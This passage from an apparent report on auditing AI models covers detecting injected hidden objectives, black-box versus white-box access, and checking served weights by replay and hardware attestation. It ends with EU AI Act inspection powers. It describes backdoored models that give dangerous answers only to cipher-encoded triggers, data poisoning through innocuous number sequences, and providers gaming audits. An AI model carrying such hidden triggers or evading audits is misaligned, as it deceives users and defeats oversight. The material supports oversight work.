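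| What the agent could use | AUC | Attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| Training data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Harm benchmark | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| All tools | 0.811 | 56.2% |

Questioning both models with no other access was hardly better than guessing, because many of the attacks had a trigger. In one attack, the tuned model gave dangerous answers only to requests in a secret cipher. The agent learned the cipher from three training examples, encoded a request for bomb-making instructions and sent it to both models. The original model gave a confused reply, while the tuned one answered the request. The agent used the training data to work out what to ask, and the comparison confirmed that the fine-tuning had changed the answer.

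The 1% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless jobs. The attacks were meant to remove safety rules, while a dataset that slightly favours one shoe brand might look much more innocent. One attack used only number sequences written by a misaligned model, with no visible sign of what a model trained on them would learn. An agent that reads a few examples at a time could easily miss either kind of dataset.

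An auditor of a commercial model also depends on the provider to hand over all the data. In the auditing game, the teams received a representative sample, but a dishonest provider could leave out the examples that matter. The auditor would have to retrain the model, at great expense, to prove that data was missing.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a model's outputs alone can't support a thorough audit. There are too many possible prompts to try, so the auditor's choice of prompts shapes the result. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. The auditor also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it, and an injected objective could be in either.

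The paper recommends white-box access and what it calls outside-the-box access, meaning training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. White-box access does not include any of these. To protect trade secrets, the provider could let auditors run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights.

The opposing argument is that an audit has to examine a model's answers because users receive answers, not weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Outsiders can also collect answers without the provider's permission. A journalist who suspects a chatbot of promoting a brand can test it immediately, while a request for the weights would probably be refused and would alert the provider.

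The two positions are compatible, since *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for a minimum level of access and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Its claim that black-box results are faithful holds only if the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. *AuditBench* doesn't refute Casper and colleagues either, because an auditor with the weights can also use all the black-box tools. On the evidence so far, the training data and a clean earlier version of the model are the most valuable additions for finding an injected objective. Access to the weights alone has helped less consistently.

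### Linking the inspected model to the service

A provider could show the auditor clean weights and serve different ones to the public, or serve the same weights with an undisclosed system prompt. The auditor therefore needs some way to check that the inspected model matches the service people use.

A difference test can provide part of this link without the provider's help. The auditor runs the inspected weights with the disclosed system prompt and settings, and compares the answers with those that ordinary accounts receive. The auditor can use the rank test or, if they suspect a particular brand, count its mentions.

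The inspection can also guide the outside test. If the training data contains a suspicious set of conversations with journalists, the auditor can ask the public service similar questions. But a difference test on ordinary questions may still miss altered weights that affect the outputs only under narrow conditions.

With the provider's cooperation, the auditor could also replay real requests. The provider would save the full input and the random numbers used to choose each token, and users would supply copies of the answers they received. The auditor would then run the inspected weights with the same inputs and random numbers, and the answers should match apart from small rounding effects. By the 3/p rule, replaying about 300 randomly chosen answers should catch a provider that alters 1% of its answers. The users' copies are essential because a dishonest provider could falsify its own records.

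Hardware attestation replaces some of this sampling with cryptography. The auditor computes a hash of the inspected weights, system prompt and serving software. When the provider's server starts, a protected part of its processor computes a hash of what the server has loaded. The processor signs this hash and a random number that the auditor has just sent, using a key traceable to the manufacturer. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old signature. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the server has loaded the software and weights that the auditor inspected.

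This attestation covers only one server, and the provider could still send most customers to another. To prevent that, each user's app would have to check the signed report itself and encrypt the user's messages with a key that only the attested server can use. The hash must also cover everything that can change an answer, including filters and any software that inserts advertisements, although it would not cover web pages that the chatbot retrieves during a conversation. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Attestation also can't show that the inspected weights are free of a hidden objective, so its usefulness depends on how well they were inspected.

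### What regulators in the EU can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators much deeper access than outsiders have. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks from the most powerful models, or to check whether the provider is meeting its obligations when the information the office has requested is insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this work.

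Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, such access may include model weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Access to the hosting infrastructure is especially useful because it could let inspectors check which weights and prompts the public service uses.

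The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access, which would make it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and prepare clean answers. The list doesn't name training data, although employee-level access might include it.

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Such requests normally come before an evaluation.

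The AI Office may not be able to use these powers against a model that secretly promotes running shoes. That would hardly count as a systemic risk, so the office would need to suspect that the provider had breached one of its obligations under the Act. A secret political loyalty in a widely used model would be a stronger case. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints hold these powers, so researchers and journalists gain no right of access. But Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. Outsiders could use them to report suspicious comparisons, and employees could use them to share internal documents.
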